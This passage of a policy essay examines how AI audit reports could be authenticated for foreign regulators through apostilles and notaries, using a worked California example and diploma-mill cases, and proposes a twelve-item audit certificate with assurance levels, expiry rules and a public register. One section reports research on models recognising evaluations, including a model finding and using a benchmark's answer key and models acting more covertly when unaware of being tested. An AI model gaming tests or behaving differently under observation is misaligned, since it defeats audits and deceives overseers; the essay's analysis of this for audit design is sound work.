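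Suppose the lead auditor signs the full report before a notary, and the developer then blacks out a third of it for publication. The notary's certificate applies to the full version. If the developer sends that certificate to the Swiss regulator in Bern with the redacted version, the regulator cannot tell from the apostille or the certificate whether the auditor approved the deletions. The auditor could solve this by also signing the redacted version before a notary, with a sentence confirming that the deletions do not change the findings. The Act does not require this, so the developer would have to ask for it when hiring the audit firm.

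Because the report is filed with the state, an official at the agency could also certify that a document is a true copy of it. That certificate would be a public document, and the apostille would show the official's name. The regulator would then know that it had the same text as the Illinois authorities, which a notary's certificate cannot establish. But the Act does not provide for such a certificate, so the agency would have to be willing to issue one. The certificate also would not show whether anybody at the agency had examined the findings.

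#### Proof of the auditor's standing

Licences and extracts from official registers are administrative documents. If a state licensed or registered AI auditors, an auditor could get an apostille for the licence or extract directly and send it with the notarised report. The regulator would then have official evidence of the auditor's standing as well as proof of the signature.

California's planned registry of AI auditors could supply such extracts once it is running. DLA Piper describes a federal discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Until a licence or registry is available, an audit firm can send only private evidence of its competence, such as staff biographies and references. If the regulator wanted these authenticated, each would need its own notarial certificate.

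### Evaluations and certificates under EU law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

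The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, except in certain cases, for instance if the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if the signatory has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signatories include any available reports from these evaluators in a longer report on the model, which they send to the Commission's AI Office.

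An external evaluator will usually be a private firm, a non-profit or a group of academics. In most cases its report will not be a public document, though this depends on the law of the country where it signs. When the report is not a public document, the route to an apostille is the same as in the United States, through a notary or another certifying official.

EU law does not provide a conformity certificate for general-purpose models. The AI Act provides certificates only under its rules on high-risk systems, such as certain medical and biometric products. For some of these systems, a notified body, which is an assessment body designated by a member state, examines the product or the maker's quality system and issues a certificate. The provider of a high-risk system also signs a declaration of conformity. If a company built a diagnostic tool for hospitals on top of a general-purpose model,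 it might need a certificate for the tool. That certificate would cover the tool in its intended use, and a regulator could not treat it as approval of the underlying model. Even if the model's developer had followed the code in full, it would have correspondence with the AI Office but no certificate to present in Bern.

The AI Office could in principle produce a document of its own, because the Commission has powers to evaluate general-purpose models. The difficulty is that the Commission is not a state, and the Convention does not directly address documents from international organisations. An HCCH working group looked at this problem for patents, court papers and similar documents, and recommended three solutions, which HCCH's governing council approved in 2018:

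- The Competent Authority of the host state keeps sample signatures of the organisation's officials and issues apostilles directly.
- A notary in the host state authenticates the document or a copy, and the apostille relates to the notary's certificate.
- The host state designates a government office that holds the sample signatures. The office authenticates the document, and the apostille relates to that authentication.

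Other parties to the Convention cannot reject an apostille merely because the underlying document comes from an international organisation. Belgium could therefore issue apostilles for findings that Commission officials sign in Brussels. An international AI agency could use the same solutions if states created one and its host state was a party to the Convention.

### Reports by government institutes

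The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and belongs to a government department, so its staff are public officials. If one of them signed a report in an official capacity, UK law would very probably treat the report as an administrative document. The Foreign Secretary's office could then attach an apostille to the report itself, with the signing official's name and post in items 2 and 3. This is the only document in the table for which an apostille could readily certify a signature from the body that did the testing.

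In practice the institute publishes its findings online, without a signature or seal. HCCH accepts that an unsigned document can be a public document if the law of the state of origin treats it as one, but the Competent Authority must still be able to verify its origin. A clerk in London cannot do this by comparing signatures, because a printout has none. The simplest solution is for the institute to sign a copy on request. Otherwise a notary or solicitor could certify the printout, but the apostille would then relate to that certificate, and the advantage of having an official report would be lost.

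The institute depends on developers' cooperation because British law does not require them to submit their models. Its reports are also not certificates. When the government founded the institute in 2023, it said the evaluations were not meant to designate any system as safe. A reader in Switzerland would get test results from a credible public body, but no verdict on whether the developer had met a standard.

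A signed report from the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would raise the same issues. Because the centre is part of the federal government, the apostille would come from the US State Department rather than from a state official.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Companies already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, unlike the other documents. No general law requires them, though customers may. The certification bodies that sign them are mostly private, so a certificate usually has to be notarized before it can receive an apostille.

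These certificates usually last three years, with annual checks, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw them earlier. An apostille never expires, and HCCH notes that even an expired public document can normally still receive one. A company could therefore present a lapsed certificate with a valid apostille. The regulator should ask the certification body whether the certificate is still in force, since the apostille register would not show that it had lapsed.

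An accreditation can be easier to authenticate than the certificates that depend on it. Germany's national accreditation body is organized as a private company, but it has public authority by law, and its decision to accredit a certification body is an administrative act. A German certification body could probably get an apostille for its accreditation directly, but its certificates for AI companies would still have to go through a notary. In countries where the accreditation body has no such authority, both documents might need a notary.

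### A worked example from California

Suppose an audit firm in San Francisco reviews a developer's controls under the White House accord. The lead auditor, Helen Park, finishes the report in February 2027, and the developer wants to submit it to the Swiss health regulator with an apostille.

Park first has to see a notary. California notaries generally may not certify copies of private documents, so the developer cannot simply take in a photocopy and have it declared a true copy. Park must appear herself with the report, or with a signed statement that she attaches to it. The notary, Daniel Ruiz, checks her identity document and can then do one of two things:

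- In an *acknowledgment*, Ruiz certifies that Park appeared and acknowledged the signature as hers.
- In a *jurat*, Park swears or affirms before Ruiz that her statement is true, and signs it in front of him.

The jurat gives a reader slightly more assurance, because Park could be prosecuted for perjury if she knowingly lied. HCCH describes the same technique for translators, who can swear before a notary that a translation is accurate. But Ruiz does not check the statement for either kind of certificate, and California requires both to carry a notice that the notary has verified only the signer's identity, not the truthfulness, accuracy or validity of the document.

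The firm should also decide whether to have the report and its technical annexes notarised together. An apostille in principle certifies the signature or seal of a single official, so separate notarial certificates could each require their own apostille. HCCH points out that an applicant can have documents notarised as a bundle, which then needs only one. If Park signs electronically, the firm will need a paper version of the report unless the Competent Authority issues e-Apostilles.

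The developer then applies to the California Secretary of State, the Competent Authority for documents that the state's notaries sign. A clerk compares Ruiz's signature and seal with the state's records. The clerk has no reason to look up Park or her firm, and no record in which to do so. The completed apostille would read roughly as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Country | United States of America |
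| 2. has been signed by | Daniel Ruiz |
| 3. acting in the capacity of | Notary Public, State of California |
| 4. bears the seal/stamp of | Daniel Ruiz, Notary Public, State of California |
| 5. at | Sacramento, California |
| 6. the | 8 March 2027 |
| 7. by | Secretary of State, State of California |
| 8. No. | The apostille's own number |
| 9. Seal/stamp | The seal of the State of California |
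| 10. Signature | The Secretary of State's signature |

The apostille does not name Park, her firm, the developer or the model, so the Swiss regulator has to look for those names in the underlying documents. The apostille certifies Ruiz's signature, and Ruiz's certificate identifies Park. Only Park's report identifies the developer and contains the findings. A Swiss official who had handled few notarised documents might even think Ruiz's name at item 2 was a mistake.

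If Park had no training and had invented every finding, Ruiz and the clerk would have followed the same steps, and all ten entries on the apostille could be the same. HCCH therefore lists it as an abuse to use an apostille as evidence of the content of a document behind an official certificate, and considers an apostille used this way invalid. A developer that advertised a "government-apostilled safety audit" would come close to this abuse, and the Swiss regulator would be right to ignore the claim.

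The notarial certificate also adds a second place where the papers could be tampered with. California's standard certificate wording does not have to identify the report. If the certificate is on a loose sheet, a dishonest developer could remove it, with the apostille still attached, and staple it to an earlier, more favourable report that Park had also signed. Park can make this harder by signing a one-page statement that gives the report's title, date and number of pages, and asking Ruiz to put his certificate on the same page.

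### What each route costs

The notarial route is cheap. California caps a notary's fee at $15 per signature, and in recent years the Secretary of State has charged $20 for an apostille, plus a small handling fee at the counter. Applicants who go in person can often get the apostille the same day, while postal applications may take weeks when the office is busy. Both the fees and the delay are small compared with an audit that may occupy a team of specialists for months. The price is low because the notary and the Secretary of State check very little. For less than $50, the regulator gets good evidence that Helen Park signed the document, but it must find out everything else itself.

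A certificate of filing from a state agency would also establish that the developer had given the same report to an authority with power to punish false statements. It is hard to predict how long getting one would take, because no agency has published a procedure for issuing one for an AI audit. A signed report from a government institute would be even better proof of who did the testing, but a developer cannot order one the way it orders an audit, since the institute chooses which models to test and what to publish. The wait for an extract from an auditor registry depends on how soon California opens its registry and whether other states follow.

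All of these routes require a certificate. A developer that wanted to present one in Bern in December 2026 would have to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers its management system. Auditors under the accord have not reported yet, the Illinois audits are more than a year away, and the EU has no certificate for general-purpose models. The developer could have the ISO certificate notarised and apostilled within days, but the Swiss regulator would still have no outside finding on what the model can do.

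## What an apostille leaves unproved about an audit

Helen Park's audit report went to Bern with an apostille certifying the signature, office and seal of the notary, Daniel Ruiz. The Swiss regulator wants to know about the AI model, which the apostille doesn't cover. According to HCCH, an apostille also doesn't add to the legal effect the signature and seal would have had without it.

HCCH accepts that a document's public nature may still imply that its content is true. A birth certificate, for example, is credible because the registrar who signed it is responsible for recording births correctly. The apostille confirms only that the signer held that post. In Park's case the signer is Ruiz, whose post as a notary gives him no authority on whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

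An apostille does not repair defects either. Suppose Ruiz left out the notice that California requires on his certificate. California law would determine whether the omission invalidated the certificate and how carefully the clerk in Sacramento had to check for such mistakes. The Convention does not require the clerk to check at all. If the clerk missed the omission and issued the apostille, the certificate would be as defective as before.

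During the negotiations, the British delegate asked what would happen if an authority mistakenly put an apostille on a private document. Loussouarn records the answer that the document would stay private, and the receiving state could still show that it was private under the law of the country it came from. So if the clerk wrongly attached the apostille to Park's report itself, the report would not become an official audit.

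A few Competent Authorities read the underlying document to check that it is a public document, and some can penalise people who wrongly execute public documents. But the form's ten items have no space to record such checks, so a recipient cannot tell whether anyone made them. HCCH recommends printing a warning outside the ten items: "This Apostille does not certify the content of the underlying document."

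### Evidence in the receiving state

The state of destination decides how much a foreign document proves, and it may also set extra conditions for admitting one as evidence. HCCH mentions such conditions for extradition papers. For AI audits, Switzerland could, for example, refuse to consider a report submitted without the test logs, even if the report had an apostille.

A Johannesburg dispute over legal fees, *Nimpuno v Ismail Ayob and Partners and Others*, decided by Judge Mia (2022), shows how a court can keep these matters apart. Ana Paula Nimpuno, a widow, had quarrelled with the law firm that was winding up her husband's estate. She left for Portugal in December 2020, and the following June the firm won a judgment against her in her absence. She asked the court to set it aside, relying on an affidavit she had signed before a lawyer in Portugal, who confirmed her identity. The firm objected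 that the affidavit had no apostille.

Mia rejected the objection. Rule 63, South Africa's court rule on foreign documents, required authentication but, as South African courts had applied it, not an apostille. The affidavit had been authenticated in Portugal, and nobody suggested that it was not genuine. Mia then set the judgment aside on an unrelated ground. The firm had served its summons at a house that Nimpuno had already sold, which a certificate about her signature could not have shown.

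The case is weak authority. The court marked it as not of interest to other judges, and Mia described the Convention as applying particularly to papers from prosecutors, court clerks and process-servers, which is narrower than the treaty's own list. The judge also did not rule on how much of an affidavit a court must believe. But the result fits the Convention, which does not oblige a state to require an apostille. If Swiss law allowed it, the Swiss regulator could likewise use other evidence, such as a call to Park's firm, to accept her signature.

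### Diploma mills

Diploma mills, which sell degrees for little or no study, have long known that readers expect too much of an apostille. HCCH's *The Application of the Apostille Convention to Diplomas* (2008) describes one of the largest, St Regis University, which the American authorities closed in 2005. St Regis ran about 18 other schools as fronts and claimed accreditation from Liberia, which denies having properly granted it.

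In March 2002 St Regis hired a man named Richard Novak to obtain apostilles in Washington. He followed the same routine each time:

1. Novak took a paper called an "authentication attestation" to a notary. He did not bring the diploma.
2. The notary certified that the signature on the attestation was genuine.
3. The State Department issued an apostille for the notary's certificate.
4. Novak sent the papers to St Regis, which he understood would put them with the diplomas it sold.

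Novak estimated that he made about ten trips in three years and obtained 200 to 300 documents, including authentications for countries outside the Convention. He received $150 to $250 for each. St Regis charged customers up to $1,800 for a package of several, when the State Department charged $6 per apostille. Novak later told investigators that the certificates meant nothing and that you could have attached a dog licence to them.

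On this account, the notary and the notarial certificates were genuine, and the State Department had no reason under the Convention to refuse the apostilles. Prosecutors charged eight people with fraud and money laundering, not with forging apostilles. Those involved pleaded guilty, and the organisers received prison sentences of up to three years.

HCCH warns that when an apostille and a diploma are presented together, a reader can easily assume that the apostille certifies the degree. Many of these readers are employers who have never heard of the Convention.

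HCCH's later handbook calls an apostille invalid if somebody uses it to make a false document look legitimate. This is hard to reconcile with its view that the Convention does not stop authorities from issuing an apostille for such a document. For a notarized fake degree, the most sensible reading is probably that the apostille is still good evidence of the notary's signature but no evidence that the degree is genuine.

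Some governments blocked apostilles for diploma-mill degrees by checking the school first. Before issuing an apostille for a notarised diploma, British officials looked for the school on lists of recognised institutions, and Bulgaria sent certified copies to its education authorities. Eleven governments, including those of Denmark, Japan and New Zealand, told HCCH that they would have to issue an apostille for a notarised copy of a diploma-mill degree, while El Salvador, Georgia, Ireland and Latvia said they would not. Most states that answered a 2005 questionnaire went further and refused apostilles for online degrees, which also shut out honest distance-learning colleges.

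In 2008 the HCCH's secretariat suggested that states consider checking the content of diplomas before issuing apostilles. The experts who review the treaty did not make this a duty. In 2021 they confirmed that Competent Authorities, the offices that issue apostilles, are not responsible for a document's content, and encouraged them to deal with fraud outside the apostille process. If a scheme for AI audits relied on these offices to detect bad audits, they would have to do what the experts have declined to require even for diplomas, which are far easier to check.

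### An auditor who signs without doing the work

Suppose Park had only two weeks for her audit, and the developer gave her a summary of its own safety tests. She ran no tests herself, saw no raw results and interviewed only the manager responsible for the safeguards. She then signed a report concluding that the safeguards work, and she believed it.

Like a St Regis package, her papers would have a valid apostille on a genuine notarial certificate, but the underlying claim would be unsupported.

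In some ways Park's report would be harder to deal with than a fake degree. The St Regis organisers went to prison for deliberate deception, but Park has not deceived anyone on purpose, so the criminal law may not apply to her. Her report is also not a false document, so the regulator could hardly reject the apostille by relying on HCCH's statement about false documents. It could only give the report little or no weight.

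Asking Park's firm for a copy would not help either, because the firm would confirm that the report was its own, just as St Regis could have confirmed every degree it sold. Checking with the source exposes a forged diploma from a real university because the university has no record of the student. To discover the problem, the regulator would have to find out what Park tested, what she saw and how long she spent.

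### Forged certificates and unsound audits

Suppose that 2% of the audit certificates a regulator receives are forged, and that 20% of the genuine ones rest on unsound audits. Nobody has measured either rate, but with these figures the probability that a certificate is genuine and rests on a sound audit is 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784.

| Situation | Out of 1,000 certificates presented | Genuine and sound share of those accepted |
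|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 20 forged, 196 unsound, 784 sound | 78.4% |
| Perfect authentication | 20 rejected as forged, 196 unsound, 784 sound | 80.0% |
| Half as many unsound audits | 20 forged, 98 unsound, 882 sound | 88.2% |
| Both | 20 rejected as forged, 98 unsound, 882 sound | 90.0% |

Perfect authentication removes all 20 forgeries but raises the share by less than two percentage points, while halving the number of unsound audits raises it by almost ten, even without authentication.

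Whether perfect authentication helps more than halving the share of unsound audits depends on how common forgeries and unsound audits are. If *f* is the share of certificates that are forged and *u* is the share of genuine certificates with unsound audits, the share of accepted certificates that are genuine and have sound audits is 1 − *u* with perfect authentication and (1 − *f*)(1 − *u*/2) with half as many unsound audits. Authentication is the better choice when *f* is greater than *u*/(2 − *u*). If 20% of audits are unsound, authentication is better when more than about 11% of certificates are forged. If 2% of certificates are forged, it is better when fewer than about 4% of audits are unsound.

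Cost can also reverse the ranking. At $50 each, apostilles for 1,000 certificates would cost $50,000, or $2,500 for every forgery removed. Better auditing would match that price only if halving the number of unsound audits cost about $250 per audit, which is implausible for work that can take specialists months. A regulator with very little money should therefore start with authentication. Once the forgeries are gone, however, spending more on authentication would achieve little, and a fifth of the certificates would still be unsound.

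### How a genuine audit can mislead

The calculation treats every audit as either sound or unsound, but a careful audit can support one conclusion well and still mislead a reader who draws a different one.

The auditor may have examined too little. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", which are conclusions about a whole company or system drawn from examining one part of it. Park might show convincingly that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but if the developer stores the model carelessly, a thief could still copy it and remove the safeguards.

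The developer may have restricted what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can therefore strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. A reader often cannot find out whether the developer had unfavourable findings softened or withheld.

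This problem affects even the best current audits. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lower levels rely more on information from the developer, and only at the highest level can they rule out significant deception by the developer. In January 2026, the top two levels were not yet feasible. These are expert judgements, not measurements of how often developers mislead auditors, but they mean that a certificate issued in 2026 almost certainly depends in part on the developer's honesty.

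The model may behave differently during the audit than in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that advanced models can recognise when they are being tested. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was probably taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model then found and used the answer key, so a correct answer did not prove research skill.

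Anthropic also examined models' internal activity with an interpretability method that can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. It found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of an evaluation of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In about 9% of transcripts from a separate alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said that it might be in a test. An auditor who only read what models wrote could therefore miss much of the recognition.

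A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and coding problems differ from everyday conversations in many other ways. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, provides better evidence because it altered the model's reasoning directly. The model showed more covert behaviour when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less when they introduced such reasoning. So a model's belief that it is in a test can make it look safer than it is.

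Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in settings that resemble ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety limit is 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the model passes the audit but exceeds the limit in ordinary use.

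More testing of the same kind does not reveal whether a model performs differently in test-like and ordinary settings. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this by comparing two imaginary models. One scores 1 in every test-like setting and 0 in every ordinary one, and the other scores 0.5 everywhere. Both average 0.5 over an equal mix of settings, but the differential between test-like and ordinary scores is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. To detect the differential, an auditor has to give the model the same tasks in both kinds of setting and compare the results. This is impossible for tasks that exist only as tests, such as competitive benchmarks.

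A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and how much this weakens a certificate depends on what the certificate claims. If an auditor reports that a model *can* write working malware, the finding holds even if the model knew it was being tested, because it did write the malware. A claim that the model deceives users in 5% of cases is less secure. A claim that deception stays *below* some limit is the least secure, since a model may suppress deception when it recognises a test. Unfortunately, regulators tend to want this kind of claim.

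The audit standard may also leave out what the receiving state cares about. Illinois's rules, for example, address catastrophic risk and may not cover what concerns a hospital regulator. The UK AI Security Institute found that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points on its scale between prompts phrased as questions and those phrased in other ways. This could matter a lot in a Swiss hospital, where one doctor might ask whether a patient has pneumonia and another might state that the patient has it.

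Finally, the audit may be out of date. Developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The apostille was designed for documents like birth certificates, which record a date and place that never change. An apostille on Park's report would still be valid years after the developer had replaced the model she examined.

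### What authentication is still good for

Authentication can still be useful. *The Axact Scandal and Authentication of Diplomas*, a commentary on a New York Times investigation from the legal blog Letters Blogatory, describes a case in which it would have helped. Sales agents for Axact, a Pakistani company accused of running a worldwide diploma mill, posed as American officials and pressed customers in the Middle East to buy State Department authentication certificates. Axact charged thousands of dollars for certificates that cost less than $100 to obtain lawfully. Some were real but obtained under false pretences, and others were forged.

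A recipient could have caught the forgeries by checking with the issuing office. Recipients of an AI audit can likewise use the apostille register and the clerk's signature records to detect an invented apostille or a false notary.

The low forgery rate in the calculation may depend on such checks. If regulators stopped making them, forgery would become easier and probably more common. Better auditing could even make forgery more attractive, because a forger gains most by using the name of a firm that everybody trusts. If 30% of certificates were forged, a regulator that accepted them all because it could not tell which were genuine would be right to rely on only 70% of them, even if every genuine certificate came from a perfect audit.

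The regulator needs to know that the report came from Park's firm before it can make deeper checks, such as whether the firm is competent or depends on the developer's fees. If the report later proves careless, the notarised signature makes it hard for Park to deny that she signed it. Some auditors may work more carefully for that reason, though nobody knows how many.

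## Drafting a certificate that another state can use

The apostille on Helen Park's audit report gave the Swiss regulator a notary's name but no facts about the audit. An audit certificate could state those facts on one page, using the apostille's best feature, numbered items in a fixed order. An official in Bern or Seoul would then always find the model's version at item 2.

An apostille is easy to read abroad because it consists mostly of names, dates and numbers. An audit result is harder to translate, so the certificate should use codes with published translations where possible and keep free text short. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a full audit report give the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. The certificate can state the first three and leave the rest to the report.

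No standard form exists yet. One possible form has twelve items:

| No. | Item | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Confusing the audited company with a subsidiary, or with a customer that adapted the model |
| 2 | Model and version | Applying the result to a later model sold under the same name |
| 3 | Deployment covered | Applying the result to a product with different safeguards |
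| 4 | Standard applied | Assuming that the auditor checked the reader's own rules |
| 5 | Auditor and accreditation | Relying on a firm that nobody has vetted for this kind of work |
| 6 | Access given | Reading "found no problems" as strong evidence when the auditor could see little |
| 7 | Dates | Treating an old finding as current |
| 8 | Assurance level | Giving a three-week review the weight of a year's inspection |
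| 9 | Result, with exceptions | Mistaking a qualified result for a clean pass |
| 10 | Register number | Accepting an invented or withdrawn certificate |
| 11 | Linked documents | Accepting a genuine certificate that somebody has attached to another report |
| 12 | Signature | Accepting a certificate that somebody has altered |

The auditor should fill in every item. A firm without accreditation would write "none" at item 5, because an empty box could also mean that somebody forgot.

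### Describing what the auditor examined

Developers often update a model without changing its commercial name, so item 2 needs an identifier that changes whenever the model does. One option is a cryptographic hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which is a short value that changes if the weights change even slightly. But only someone who holds the weights can compute the hash, and the Swiss regulator would normally see only the model's answers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors also develop statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. If such a signature relied only on the model's answers, a regulator could check it without the weights, though the signature might miss small changes.

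Item 3 is the hardest to fill in well. A developer may have internal research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for particular customers and copies running in a customer's own data centre. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of auditing the best-behaved product and treating it as typical. Two products with identical weights can still differ in their instructions, filters, search sources, memory and access to tools. A hospital that ran the model on its own servers might lack the filters and monitoring the auditor tested on the developer's service. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when other software lets it carry out long tasks with many tools. The item should therefore list the products and settings covered and show whether the auditor examined the company's internal systems, including the storage of the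 weights.

In item 4, the auditor should give the edition and sections of the standard applied, and state whether it is a law, an industry standard or the developer's own policy. Brundage and colleagues note that existing rules mostly require companies to have safety policies and set few substantive standards for them. An audit against such a policy can show that a company followed it, even if the policy is weak.

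The firm should name both itself and the lead auditor at item 5. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. They add that a signature would make it harder to use a lead auditor as a front for a subcontractor who did all the work.

Item 6 should include any requests that the developer refused. If the certificate records only that the auditor did not see the training logs, a foreign regulator can't tell whether the developer refused to provide them, which may be a warning sign. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses a request without adequate justification. A foreign regulator can do the same only if the certificate records the refusal.

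### Writing the result

Auditors of company accounts already use four kinds of opinion, which would work well as codes for item 9:

- A, clean: the developer met the standard.
- B, qualified: it met the standard except on the points listed.
- C, adverse: it did not meet the standard.
- D, disclaimer: the auditor could not get enough evidence to decide.

A code cannot convey findings about a model's behaviour, and neither can a test score alone, because models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that audits end in a "restricted claim", which includes the conditions under which the evidence was produced.

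The evaluation differential is a model's test rate minus its rate in ordinary use. A claim that the model stays within a limit in ordinary use fails when this differential is less than the test rate minus the limit. For example, if a model acts covertly in 2% of test runs and the limit is 10%, the claim fails when the differential is below −8 percentage points, meaning that the model acts covertly in more than 10% of ordinary runs. The certificate should give both rates and the limit so that a reader can see the margin.

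If the auditor did not measure the differential, the certificate should describe the claim about ordinary use as undetermined and give the reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish two reasons. The auditor may have lacked the access, budget or tools, and a better-equipped auditor could settle the claim. Alternatively, the task may exist only as a test, so no auditor could settle it.

### What an assurance level tells the reader

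Item 8 would use the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026:

| Level | What the audit involves | What a reader can conclude | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months on one system, with an interface to several versions, some internal documents and key interviews | Standard tests and a review of documents revealed no glaring problems | Abilities that are hard to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
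| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with partial access to internals, samples of logs and training data, decision records and interviews across the company | The auditor could reproduce a sample of the company's tests, and the company followed its procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has very probably disclosed its major training runs, and earlier findings still hold | Collusion between several parties, compromised monitoring or hardware |
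| AAL-4, very high | Continuous work by several independent teams, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company complied, even on the assumption that it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

A level measures confidence in the findings. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level is not a sign of safety.

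Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest, for example, that "most advanced" could mean companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in early and late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

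The Swiss regulator should hesitate to rely on AAL-1 alone for a decision about hospitals. At that level the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and in some other fields such a review would not count as an audit. An AAL-2 audit relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathered directly. The auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so a state that suspected deception would need at least AAL-3. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

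Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as preliminary sketches, and two honest auditors might grade the same work differently. The reader can check the level against items 6 and 7. If a certificate states AAL-2 but lists three weeks of work through a public interface, the level is wrong. The auditor should also write "AAL" out in full, because it already stands for "Authenticator Assurance Level" in online identity checks.

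### How long a certificate should last

An apostille never expires, but an audit certificate needs some way of showing when its finding no longer describes the product in use.

The simplest way is a fixed expiry date. Anyone can read it, even on paper, and neither the developer nor the auditor has to report anything. The difficulty is choosing the date. Suppose a developer makes material changes at random times, once every three months on average. The probability that a certificate still describes the product after a year is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. If *k* is the average number of changes during the certificate's term, the certificate is accurate for an average share of (1 − e⁻ᵏ)/*k* of that term:

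| Term | Average share of the term for which the certificate is accurate |
|---|---|
| One year | 25% |
| Three months | 63% |
| One month | 85% |

The rate of change is invented, but the conflict is real. A one-month certificate would expire before the auditor could finish another AAL-2 audit.

A certificate could instead expire when a defined material change occurs. It would then last as long as the product stays the same, and the developer would not pay for a new audit merely because a date has passed. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. For AI, the triggers might include new weights, a new tool, a looser filter or a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues point out that experts have not agreed on what should trigger recertification. If the triggers are too sensitive, certificates will lapse every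 week over trivial updates, but if they are too lax, a developer could loosen a filter ten times by small amounts without a review. Comparing each new version with the one the auditor examined, rather than with the previous version, would prevent this gradual loosening. Outsiders may still not notice a change that the developer fails to report.

Under continuous status, automated monitoring compares the product with its audited condition, and the certificate is downgraded as soon as the two diverge. This option gives the most current information and relies least on the developer's reports, but it is also the most expensive, and most of the monitoring systems it needs have yet to be built. Monitoring is limited at AAL-2 and extensive only at AAL-3. A foreign reader would also have to check the register every time and trust whoever runs the monitoring.

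For now, a certificate should probably lapse on a set expiry date or when a listed material change occurs, whichever comes first. Six months would be a reasonable limit at AAL-2, with a shorter one at AAL-1, where conclusions go out of date quickly. Once monitoring is good enough, a continuously updated status could replace the list of changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing behaviour automatically. A new model would therefore invalidate the findings about the old one, but findings about the company's board might remain valid.

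### A public register of certificates

A printed certificate cannot show that the auditor has withdrawn it, so the reader needs a register. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker, run by an oversight body, that would show each company's policies, the rules that apply to it, its lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. For use abroad, each certificate would also need a status:

- *Valid*: the expiry date has not passed, and nobody has reported or detected a material change.
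- *Suspended*: something may have invalidated the result, and the auditor is reviewing it. Readers should not rely on the certificate in the meantime.
- *Withdrawn*: the auditor or the oversight body no longer stands behind the result.
- *Expired*: the date has passed, which is no sign that anything was wrong.

A withdrawal must state the date from which the certificate is no longer sound. A certificate withdrawn because the developer replaced the model in June was still sound in May. If the auditor never did the work, the certificate was unsound from the first day, and a regulator that relied on it must revisit its decision. The register should therefore keep old entries with their full history.

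The rules on who can change a certificate's status matter as much as the status categories. A developer's report of a material change should suspend the certificate automatically, but only the auditor should be able to restore it. The oversight body should be able to suspend all of a firm's certificates while it investigates the firm. Suspensions also need a time limit, perhaps 60 days, after which the certificate is withdrawn. Otherwise a developer that expected a bad result could let the review drag on.

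Apostille registers provide information only on request, which suits documents that do not change. An AI certificate can be suspended, so its register should also alert regulators who have asked for updates on it. Each response should be dated and digitally signed, so that a developer cannot present last month's confirmation of validity as current. The published reason for a suspension may have to be vague, because disclosing that a cyberattack filter has failed would help attackers.

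The register could also make unfavourable audits harder to hide. If the auditor had to obtain the register number before starting work, an abandoned audit would leave a visible entry with no result. The Swiss regulator could then ask the developer what happened.

### Binding the certificate to the report

Item 11 of the audit certificate identifies the audit report by its hash, whereas the apostille form does not identify the document it accompanies. Finding a second file with the same hash is not feasible, so a matching hash shows that a file is the report the certificate refers to.

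When the report is final, the auditor computes its hash, enters it at item 11 and signs the completed certificate with a private key that only the firm holds. The recipient makes three checks:

1. Compute the hash of the report received and compare it with item 11. A different report, or one with a single altered figure, will not match.
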